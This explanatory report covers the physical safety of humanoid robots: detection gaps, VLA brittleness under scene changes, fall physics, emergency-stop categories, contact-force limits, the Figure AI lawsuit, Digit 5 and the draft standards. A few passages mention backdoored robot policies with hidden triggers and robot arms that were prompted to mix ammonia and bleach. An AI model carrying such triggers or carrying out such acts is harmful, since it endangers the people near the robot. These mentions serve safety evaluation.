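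Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect than adults because they take up less of the image. If so, adding pictures of children to the training data may not be enough, and a sharper camera might help more. The gap could also be smaller for an indoor robot that sees children from two metres away, though a child standing close to a humanoid may be below its head camera's view.

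Evidence is mixed on whether detectors perform worse on pedestrians with darker skin. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that they did, and that the training set had about 3.5 times as many examples of people with lighter skin. Li, Chen and colleagues note that this study used one dataset and two general-purpose detectors. In their own tests, three of the four general-purpose detectors missed significantly more people with lighter skin, while the four specialized pedestrian detectors showed no significant difference. Their skin-tone comparison also used only one dataset, with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. The studies suggest that the gap depends on the detector and the images, so a manufacturer cannot rely on either result for its own robot.

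There are no comparable miss rates for wheelchair users. Hundt and colleagues cite near-hits of a wheelchair user who moves backwards by pushing with their feet, and wheelchair users trapped on a sidewalk. A detector or motion predictor trained mostly on people who walk forwards might misjudge such movement. Li, Chen and colleagues labelled their images by gender, age and skin tone, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

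These miss rates are not accident rates. A vehicle captures many successive images of a pedestrian and may also have a distance sensor, so missing someone in one image need not cause a collision. The rates also do not come from humanoids. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that a humanoid's face detection, gaze tracking and speech recognition may inherit similar gaps, but does not measure them.

### Policies that memorise a scene

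Training data can also leave out ordinary variations in a room. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of these scenes, including the camera position, lighting, instruction wording and object placement. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual rules, under which a policy trains only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each of 10,030 variants once. The table shows success rates for two models that Fei and colleagues tested and for a newer one, *ΔWAM* (2026).

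| Change to the scene | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 15.8% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 96.2% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% |

The three models performed almost equally well in the original scenes, so a buyer could not have told from the standard score which one could handle a bumped camera.

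Newer models are more robust on average, but not in every respect. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an overall LIBERO-Plus score of 84.6% for π₀.₅, the successor to π₀. The model introduced in that study coped well with changes in lighting and background, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO but 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. Success also depends on the size of the change. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 90.5% success at the benchmark's easiest level and 56.3% at its hardest.

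*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar test in which moving the objects reduced success on one group of tasks to zero for OpenVLA and π₀ and to 38% for π₀.₅. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) describes a method that raised π₀'s average success on LIBERO-PRO from 36.0% to 40.5%. That gain is modest, given that results on other benchmarks had a standard deviation as high as 3.9 percentage points across three training runs.

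A policy can do well in training without learning the task. If each training scene always comes with the same instruction, the image I alone reveals the task. A policy that uses only I and the joint state q, and ignores the instruction ℓ, can then reproduce the recorded movements a just as well:

π(a | I, ℓ, q) = π(a | I, q)

Similarly, if the soup can is always in roughly the same place, moving there works as well as finding the can.

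Fei and colleagues found signs of both shortcuts. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the requested object in the same scene, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, models still tended to go for the original object, and success fell almost to zero. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target reduced their success considerably.

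Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong even for OpenVLA-OFT, which did much worse on long tasks without an instruction and lost 15.6 percentage points when the instruction was reworded. *SimpleMemVLA* notes that the benchmark's official instructions for the other six kinds of change contain leftover labels such as "table 1". Odd wording may therefore account for a small part of the drops under those changes.

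In a kitchen, a robot arm that reaches for a remembered position could hit a hand or a hot pan that is now there. LIBERO-Plus does not measure this danger because it counts stopping short and hitting something as the same failure.

Extra hardware can fix part of this weakness. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses one camera on the robot arm's wrist and another that watches the whole scene. When the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

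### Wrong labels and poor demonstrations

Even when training data includes a situation, missing or wrong labels can cause a robot to learn the wrong response to it. If a person in a training image has no label, a detector usually learns to treat that part of the image as background. If labels are often missing for people who are crouching, for example, the detector learns to overlook them, and the robot may then fail to slow down. A wrong label can also pair a movement with the wrong instruction, which is a risk with automatic labelling such as Figure's.

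Careful labellers also disagree. In the pedestrian images, two people independently judged the gender and age of each clearly visible pedestrian. Their agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It would probably be lower for pedestrians who were partly hidden.

Demonstrations can conflict even when each is safe. Suppose that one operator steers a robot's hand 20 cm to the left of a glass and another steers it 20 cm to the right. A simple policy that minimizes the average squared error learns the mean of the two:

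â = (−20 + 20) / 2 = 0 cm

The robot's hand then goes straight into the glass. Many newer VLAs avoid this by learning a range of possible movements and choosing one. They can still learn bad habits that operators share, such as carrying a knife with the blade pointing outwards, because imitation training has no separate measure of safety.

### Simulators that differ from the real world

Simulation can supply training data for situations that are too expensive or dangerous to record, but it introduces errors because it only approximates friction, motor delays, joint flex and how a hand deforms under pressure. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a balance controller may learn to push off so hard that the robot's foot slips on wet tile.

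Developers try to prevent this by varying the simulated conditions, as Figure did for Helix 02. In simplified form, training looks for the network weights θ that minimize the average loss over many simulated worlds:

min over θ of E_{ξ ~ P}[loss(θ, ξ)]

Each ξ is one set of conditions, such as friction, load and motor strength, and P is the range the developer chose. The network can become robust to anything within P, but training gives little assurance about conditions outside it. Because the loss is an average, a rare but dangerous condition may also have little influence on the trained network.

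Experiments on hidden triggers give a rough idea of the gap between simulated and physical robots. Huang and colleagues' backdoored models did much worse at normal tasks on a real arm than in simulation, and Li, Zhao and colleagues' gripper attack also worked far less often on a real arm. Huang and colleagues used different tasks and training data in the two settings, so their comparison does not measure the effect of simulation alone. But both results suggest that a success rate in simulation is a poor estimate of the success rate on a physical robot.

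The LIBERO-Plus results also come from a simulator, and each test mostly changes one kind of condition. In a real home, the light, the camera angle and the objects may all change on the same day.

### Why near-misses are scarce, and what can be repaired

Demonstrations contain few dangerous moments because operators work carefully and stop when something goes wrong. Developers often discard failed episodes, and they should not stage dangerous ones, such as a child running in front of a heavy robot, to collect data. The data therefore mostly shows tasks going well and seldom shows how to recover when a person gets in the way.

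Even without this selection, rare events would often be absent. If an event occurs on average λ times per hour, and independently each time, the chance that N hours of data contain no example is

P(none) = e^(−λN)

Figure's roughly 500 hours of demonstrations would have a 61% chance of containing no example of an event that happens once in 1,000 hours. But 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would encounter that event about eight times a day.

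Simulation can fill part of this gap, because a developer can make a simulated person step in front of a robot a million times without hurting anyone. However, the simulated person moves only in ways the software allows, and a developer who has never thought of a wheelchair user travelling backwards will not simulate one. Accounts from the people concerned can therefore be as valuable as more computing power.

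Corrective data deals with a weakness of plain imitation. A small error takes the robot to a position that no operator demonstrated, where its next error is likely to be larger. If each action chunk has a 1% chance of taking the robot into unfamiliar territory, the chance of completing 100 chunks without this happening is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Hundt and colleagues describe a form of imitation learning in which the robot acts while a person specifies what they would have done instead. These corrections add examples of recovery from the robot's own mistakes and make the policy more robust, but the method is harder on the person giving them. The corrections also cover only the situations the robot reaches during training. Letting a humanoid nearly hit someone to obtain a correction would be dangerous, so the most important corrections have to come from simulation, dummies or staged low-speed tests.

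An uncertainty estimate tries to recognise an unfamiliar situation while the robot is working. One method trains K copies of a policy and measures how much their proposed actions differ:

u = (1/K) Σₖ ‖aₖ − ā‖²

Here aₖ is the action proposed by copy k and ā is the average of the proposed actions. If u exceeds a threshold, the robot can slow down or ask for help. This can work when a camera angle makes the copies disagree. It offers little protection against a bias or wrong label that all the copies learned from the same data, because they may agree on the wrong action. For example, every copy may miss a child and treat the floor as empty.

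A low threshold stops the robot for harmless changes in lighting, while a high one lets it continue when it should stop. Stopping is also a safer response to uncertainty for an arm bolted to a table than for a humanoid in mid-step.

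## Falls, contact forces and the emergency stop

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power to its motors. Springs then clamp brakes onto the joints, and the arm, bolted to the floor, stays where it is. Engineers have therefore long treated "no power" as a safe state.

Pressing the emergency stop on a standing two-legged robot can make the heavy machine fall on people nearby, because it stays upright only while its balance controller constantly corrects the joints. If the joints go limp, the robot collapses. If brakes lock the joints, the robot keeps its shape but can still tip over, because in mid-step its weight is often not above the supporting foot.

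### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the motors lose power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes hold the arm | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold it | Can finish its step, but falls when the power goes off unless it has first reached a stable posture |
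| 2 | Stays on after the stop | Holds its position under power | Stands and keeps balancing while its battery, sensors and controller work |

A category 2 stop is the gentlest for a humanoid, but the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a motor that still has power could move again. A category 2 stop also relies on the robot's sensors and balance software, which may have caused the emergency.

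A safety device can itself cause a fall, as Agility Robotics found with its robot Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early Digit that had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall whenever it lost contact with that controller. Later versions have a safety PLC, a small industrial computer that can step in when the main software makes a mistake. They also have a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

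Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions have performance level d, the second-highest of five grades for reliability. But during a category 1 stop, something must also keep the robot balanced until it comes to rest. If the ordinary balance controller does this, a crash of that controller could still make the robot fall, however reliable the PLC is. The published descriptions do not specify which computer does the balancing.

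### How hard a falling robot hits

A simple model gives an idea of the danger. Take a robot of height L = 1.7 m and mass m = 70 kg, treat it as a uniform rod standing on end, and let it tip over from rest with its feet fixed in place. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, which releases

E = mgL/2 = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 580 J

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. All of this energy goes into rotation. A uniform rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so its rotation speed ω at the floor follows from

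½ (mL²/3) ω² = mgL/2, so ω² = 3g/L

The head is a distance L from the feet and lands at

v = ωL = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

This is about 25 km/h. An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.8 m/s.

The table compares this robot with a smaller one, roughly the size of a Unitree G1, and with Agility's newest model, Digit 5. Digit 5's height and mass come from *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026).

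| Robot | Height | Mass | Speed of the head at the floor | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-sized example | 1.7 m | 70 kg | 7.1 m/s | 580 J |
| Smaller example | 1.3 m | 35 kg | 6.2 m/s | 220 J |
| Digit 5 | 1.81 m | 129 kg | 7.3 m/s | 1,150 J |

The head's impact speed does not depend on the robot's mass, so the smaller robot's head lands almost as fast as the larger one's. The smaller robot releases much less energy when it falls, though, because it is lighter and shorter.

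The robot would hit a standing person before it reached the floor. When it has tipped by an angle θ from upright, its head moves at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

When the falling 1.7 m robot has tilted about 45°, its head is 1.2 m above the floor, roughly the height of an adult's chest or a young child's head, and moving at 3.8 m/s. It could hit someone lying on the floor at the full 7.1 m/s.

A real fall can be milder or worse than the modelled one. Bending knees, friction in the gears and an outstretched arm can absorb energy, while a heavy battery high in the torso, a push or the robot's walking speed can add some. The model also leaves out sliding feet and motors that are still running. It does not predict injury, which depends on how much of the energy reaches the person, where on the body, and through what kind of surface.

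### Sitting down before the power goes off

A robot can avoid most of this by sitting or kneeling before its motors lose power. If its feet, knees or seat then form a wide enough base, it can stay in that posture without balancing. Lowering the 70 kg robot's centre of mass by 40 cm removes about 275 J from a possible fall, nearly half the total. The leg motors absorb this energy gradually, whereas in a fall the floor or a person would absorb it all at once.

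The robot has to start sitting down early. A 1.7 m rod that begins at rest with a 5° lean takes about 0.8 seconds to reach 30° and another 0.4 seconds to hit the floor. Once a robot is toppling, it may have time to put out an arm or bend its knees, but hardly enough to sit down in an orderly way.

To sit down, the robot also needs working hips, knees and ankles, a tilt sensor, balance software and a few seconds of power. A reserve supply could cover a sudden battery failure but not a broken knee. Sitting therefore works better when a person approaches, or when the robot notices a fault early, than after a sudden mechanical failure. The robot must also check that the floor behind it is clear, because it could otherwise land on someone.

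Suppose that a robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to sit. Safety engineers commonly assume that people approach a machine at 1.6 m/s, so during that time the person covers

1.6 × (0.3 + 2) ≈ 3.7 m

A robot as tall as Digit 5 could fall on anyone within about 1.8 m. To sit down before someone comes within that range, it would have to detect them about 5.5 m away. The 5.5 m figure depends on two assumed times, but it shows why blind corners are a problem. Stopping upright is quicker than sitting down, but the robot must then keep its balance.

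### Limits on contact force and pressure

Collaborative robots are mostly fixed arms that work beside people without a fence. Some are allowed to touch a person if the contact stays below the limits that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets for different regions of the body. The specification distinguishes clamping, where the robot holds a body part against something, from a brief impact after which the person can move away.

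| Body region | Maximum force when clamping | Maximum force in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given; designers must prevent impacts |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None given; designers must prevent impacts |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg object. Pressure has separate limits, because a sharp edge hurts more than a flat palm at the same force. If a robot presses on someone's breastbone with 140 N through a 50 cm² palm, the pressure is 2.8 N/cm². Through a 0.5 cm² edge, it is 280 N/cm², more than twice the clamping limit of 120 N/cm². The pressure limits come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so exceeding one does not necessarily cause an injury, and the limits are a poor guide to what is safe for children.

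The specification also gives a way to turn a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body as a spring with stiffness k, so that

v_max = F_max / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If a 70 kg humanoid walks into someone with its whole mass behind the contact, the limit of 280 N allows a speed of about 0.35 m/s, far below a normal walking pace. Halving the robot's mass raises the allowed speed only to 0.41 m/s, so making a humanoid lighter is not enough to let it walk at a normal pace.

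The force from a fall far exceeds these limits. On impact, the end of a tipping rod acts like an object with a third of the rod's mass, or 23 kg here. At 3.8 m/s, the same formula gives a force on the chest of about 2,300 N, eight times the limit. This figure is rough because a chest does not behave like a simple spring under such a blow.

Engineers test a robot arm by running it into a measuring device at the places where it might hit or trap someone. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, described a prototype device that compresses like different parts of the body and measures static and dynamic forces. An arm that repeats one programmed path may need only a few such tests.

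A humanoid needs many more. Failure First, a blog on AI and robot failures, points out that the force limits assume an arm bolted to a table, whereas a walking robot can approach a person from any direction. Testing 30 points on the robot against 29 on the body, in ten postures and at three speeds, would take

30 × 29 × 10 × 3 = 26,100 tests

Engineers would find it difficult to identify the worst cases to concentrate on when a VLA chooses the movements, because it may choose differently next time. The robot's effective mass also changes with its posture and load. Even a bump that is harmless in itself can make the robot lose its balance, and a measuring device at the point of contact would not detect that danger.

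A test dummy could capture more of what happens in a robot collision. NIST, the US standards institute, has published slides proposing one that would draw on injury data beyond the specification. Balance needs separate tests. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that a group of more than 60 specialists called for measurable definitions of stability and tests of how robots respond to a fall. A draft standard for balancing robots is meant to fill part of this gap.

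### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleges that the company fired him for warning about such dangers. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel's complaint alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which people feel pain. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in the steel door.

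Gruendel also claims that Figure cut back a safety plan he had shown to investors, and that its chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. A summary by the law firm DDG includes a further allegation that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Gruendel says that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after he had warned its executives.

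Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement.

The press accounts do not give the raw forces, the contact area or the part of the body that Gruendel had in mind, so outsiders cannot check his two comparisons. Forces far above the pain limits would not be unusual, since many industrial arms can exceed those limits, which is why factories fence the arms off. Whether Figure's robots endangered employees depends more on what kept people and robots apart, and on whether the speed and force limits worked during the tests. The measurements are of blows from a moving robot, so they do not show how often one falls.

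### Digit 5 and work without a fence

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without a fence. Earlier Digits work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, as saying that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

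Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people. A separate safety system, running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot, processes the sensor data. When the robot detects someone, it can walk around them, stop or sit down. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it detects people in time.

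Agility Robotics calls its goal "cooperative safety", which it defines as sharing a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. This is more modest than safe contact. Digit 5 is meant to avoid touching people, so its safety depends mainly on detecting them. At 129 kg, it could easily exceed the contact limits if detection failed. Its first customers are workplaces with trained staff, where it is unlikely to meet children, whom person detectors miss more often than adults. Agility expects shops and homes to require much more advanced technology and stronger evidence.

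A second layer of protection comes from outside the robot. The safety company FORT Robotics is supplying a hand-held stop control and a system that gives the robot information beyond what its own sensors detect (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Sensors on a wall could detect a person behind a corner before the robot can, giving it some of the extra metres it needs to sit down. They would also add a wireless link that has to be reliable and secure.

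No outside assessment of Digit 5 appears to have been completed yet. A laboratory recognized by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, inspected an earlier Digit at an e-commerce warehouse, and the robot passed. Agility announced this in November 2025, according to Pearl (2026) in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*. But Agility Robotics acknowledges in *Beyond the Hype* that such inspections apply only to the site inspected. The result also concerns an older robot that worked behind barriers, so it is little evidence that the new one is safe without them.

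Quartz (2026) reports that the two companies next plan to check Digit's software, AI components and cybersecurity at an inspection laboratory run by Nvidia, before seeking final certification from a third party. Nvidia says a US accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. But Nvidia also supplies the computer and part of the software that detects people, so a customer has good reason to wait for the independent certificate. The first deliveries are due in the first half of 2027.

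### Trapped fingers and battery fires

A joint can crush a finger even when the robot is standing still. The force grows towards the joint's axis. A motor with a torque of 50 N·m presses with

F = 50 N·m / 0.05 m = 1,000 N

on a finger 5 cm from the axis, about seven times the clamping limit. Sitting down closes the gaps at the knees and hips, so a posture that prevents a fall can create this hazard for someone who tries to steady the robot. An emergency stop may not free the finger either, because a brake that locks the joint also keeps it closed. Manufacturers can cover the gaps or leave at least 25 mm, enough for a finger, and can provide a way to move the joint by hand after a stop.

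A stop button also leaves the battery charged. If a fall, a fault or overcharging damages a lithium-ion cell, the cell can heat up until it ignites its neighbours, sometimes long after the damage. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, so charging has to deliver energy about ten times as fast as the robot uses it. Charging this fast makes cooling and temperature monitoring more important, though it isn't evidence that the battery is unsafe. A strong casing and an inspection after every hard fall reduce the risk. So does a charging area away from exits, particularly for a humanoid, because a burning 129 kg robot that can no longer walk is hard to move out of the way.

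## Safety standards, certification and law

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a government agency to approve the safety of an ordinary industrial humanoid before it goes on sale. The manufacturer assesses the robot's risks, usually with the help of published standards, and the employer assesses the workplace. Standards are mostly voluntary, but they have legal consequences when a law refers to them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a court uses them to judge whether a company was careful enough.

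### Assessing one humanoid in one warehouse

ISO 12100 is the international standard that sets out the general method for assessing the risks of machinery. For example, it can be applied to a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 70 kg that carries boxes of up to 10 kg from a shelf to a conveyor belt, along an aisle that staff cross throughout the shift. A vision-language-action (VLA) model determines the robot's movements.

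The assessor first defines how the robot will be used: the loads, floor, lighting, working hours and everyone who may come near it. The definition has to include foreseeable misuse, such as a worker handing the robot a box instead of putting it on the shelf, or pulling its arm to hurry it along. The assessor can leave children out only if something actually keeps them out of the aisle.

The next step is to list the hazards, including those that arise during installation, cleaning, battery changes and repair. The robot may fall on someone, walk into them, drop a box or trap a finger. It may also block a fire exit with a box, which a list of purely mechanical hazards would not include.

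The assessor then estimates the risk of each event. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, offers a simple decision chart with three questions. Would the injury be slight or serious, meaning normally irreversible? Are people exposed rarely or often? Could they avoid the harm once it began? The answers lead to a required performance level (PL) for the safety function that guards against the event, from a (lowest) to e (highest). For this robot, they might be:

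| Event | Injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinches fingers against the shelf, with grip force already limited | Slight | Often | Usually | b |
| Moves during a battery change | Serious | Rarely | Hardly | d |
| Walks into someone | Serious | Often | Usually | d |
| Falls on someone beside it | Serious | Often | Hardly | e |

These are judgements, and another assessor might decide that a worker in a narrow aisle can hardly avoid a walking robot either. The chart is also only guidance, because a standard for a particular kind of machine can set the required level itself. The last row helps to explain why makers first deploy their robots behind fences. If a barrier keeps people away except for rare interventions, exposure drops from "often" to "rarely" and the required level drops from e to d. Safety laser scanners, the usual devices for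 detecting people near a machine, typically reach only level d.

Before choosing electronic safeguards, the assessor looks for changes to the design or the job. Lower shelves let the robot keep its load near its centre of mass, and a separate walkway keeps most staff out of the aisle. Safeguards address the risks that remain, and warnings and training come last.

This robot might need four safety functions: slow down when a person approaches, stop or sit before the person is close enough for the robot to fall on them, limit the grip force, and stay still after a stop until someone deliberately restarts it. The engineers state what triggers each function, what the robot must do and how quickly. They also choose the stop category for each function, since cutting the power could make the robot fall.

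Engineers verify that the finished system does what they specified. They calculate the reliability of each safety function and then cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging a scanner, crashing the main computer or moving a dummy into the aisle while the robot is mid-step. The manufacturer records the results, the assumptions and the remaining risks, and tells the employer what it needs to know.

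An accident, a near miss or a relevant change requires reopening the assessment. A new gripper or a wet floor is clearly a relevant change. A software update can be one too, because a robot with a retrained VLA may reach over a shelf that it used to walk around.

### What performance level d promises

Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when needed.

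| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

PL d therefore means between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The figure applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, so engineers add the rates of its parts. With illustrative values for a scanner, a safety controller and the motor drives,

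PFH = (1 + 0.5 + 2) × 10⁻⁷ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

where PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. If 1,000 such robots each work 4,000 hours a year, the fleet will have about 1.4 dangerous failures of this function annually. Most would probably injure nobody, because the robot's self-tests may find the fault before a person steps in front of it.

PL d requires more than meeting the number. Engineers usually build two channels so that one fault cannot disable the function, monitor both for faults, and guard against causes that could disable both at once. They must also develop the software by a controlled process, with a specification, reviews and tests.

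A failure rate of once in several million hours describes accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. A PL d protective stop may therefore be reliable and still easy to defeat if an attacker can switch it off through an open maintenance port.

### Why makers put a separate layer around the policy

A learned policy does not fit these grades. Engineers know roughly how often a relay or a processor fails and can specify exactly what a stop circuit must do, but nobody can specify the correct movement for every image a VLA might receive. A VLA's mistakes also depend more on the scene than on its hours of operation, so it may work for months and then fail every time someone wears a reflective jacket. A second copy trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake. Demonstrating PL d by testing alone would take millions of hours without a dangerous failure, and retraining could make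 the result obsolete.

Makers therefore usually leave the policy ungraded and put a small, conventionally engineered safety layer between it and the motors. In simplified form, the layer applies this rule:

If d ≥ d_min, v ≤ v_max and F ≤ F_max, carry out the policy's movement; otherwise, make a protective stop.

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, v is the robot's speed and F is the contact force. The layer needs its own trustworthy measurements of all three. Engineers can analyse such a rule much as they analyse the controls of a press, and they can stop a movement without knowing why the VLA chose it.

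The safety layer can stop a fixed arm by cutting its power. On a humanoid, the layer still depends on the balance controller, which may be a neural network that is difficult to assign a performance level. Having the robot sit down early, using a tethered frame or keeping people out of falling range reduces that dependence.

The layer also cannot catch an act that is gentle but harmful. When Sun and colleagues had robot arms pour ammonia and bleach into one cup, the danger came from the liquids, and the arms could have poured them without exceeding any ordinary speed or force limit. A humanoid could likewise bring a patient the wrong medicine. Preventing such harm requires checking the plan and the objects, as RoboGuard does, but no such check has as much evidence of reliability as a PL d stop.

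A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can bring these different kinds of evidence together. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that staff in the aisle face no more than a stated risk. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the robot sits before anyone comes within falling range, with the scanner's reliability data, sitting tests and floor measurements as evidence. A good safety case also includes the conditions that would prove it wrong. For example, if staff start taking a short cut behind the robot, the claim about falling range no longer holds, even if the robot is still certified.

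### What the main standards cover

Safety standards classify robots by workplace and type of movement, but a humanoid spans several of these categories. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the British Standards Institution's page on a proposed new standard, describes the gaps between the three main ISO documents.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (part 1) and their installation (part 2) | Risks from the robot's own mobility; public places and homes |
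| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Machines that must balance actively |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Legged and wheeled balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Public places, homes and robots whose travel a person controls entirely |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Whether an authorised movement is safe |
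| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots for consumers and businesses | Industrial robots |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Any fixed pass mark or test for humanoids |

ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to revise. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition makes the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds security requirements where an attack could affect safety, and incorporates the rules for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm fixed to a mobile platform, so it can apply to a humanoid's arms in a factory, but it does not cover the legs.

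A broader successor to ISO 13482 is in preparation. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO 13482* (2024) describes a draft covering service robots in personal and commercial settings, which would suit shops and hotels better than the 2014 edition. The formal consultation closed in November 2024. The catalogue gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date but still listed the text as unpublished after that date.

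IEC 62443 divides a plant's network into zones and controls the links between them. Its four security levels start with accidental misuse at level 1 and then cover increasingly skilled and better-equipped attackers, up to a well-funded team at level 4. The standard is useful against a shared Bluetooth key or an unsigned update, but less so against a sign that misleads the robot's planning software, because the robot sees the sign through a camera that is working as intended.

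UL 3300 accounts for untrained people around the robot, while factory standards mostly assume there are none. Unlike the other standards in the table, UL 4600 specifies what a safety case must address, including machine learning and the monitoring of products in use, but leaves the developer to justify what level of safety is sufficient. This makes it adaptable to humanoids, but two companies can both follow it and accept quite different risks.

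### The drafts written for humanoids

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap in safety standards for robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, where national members comment on the text. It still needs a wider consultation and final approval. The German standards institute, DIN, lists it as *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which shows that Europe plans to adopt it. The European project began in January 2026.

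The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction a remote operator fully controls, so a humanoid that is covered while working autonomously could fall outside the scope when an operator takes over. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will follow.

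This draft covers balancing robots, which other drafts leave out. ISO is preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots that expressly excludes them, and another working draft sets out common requirements for industrial and service robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary from September, reports that a guide for Robot Magazine checked five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published.

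A study group at the engineering association IEEE spent more than a year identifying which standards humanoids lacked. Its September 2025 report is a plan and contains no requirements that a robot could pass or fail. According to Oitzman, the report covers stability, classification and interaction with people. The classification would group robots by physical ability, complexity of behaviour and area of use, so that a company could tell which standards apply to its robot. It caused some of the longest arguments. The work on interaction includes whether people can tell what a robot is about to do and how much training they need.

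Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months, until between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that humanoids could not be deployed in volume before 2027. Makers had shipped tens of thousands by the autumn of 2026, although few went to factories and warehouses. Oitzman's narrower point, that humanoids could not work closely with people until the standards were ready, has proved more accurate.

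*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer examined security or standards.

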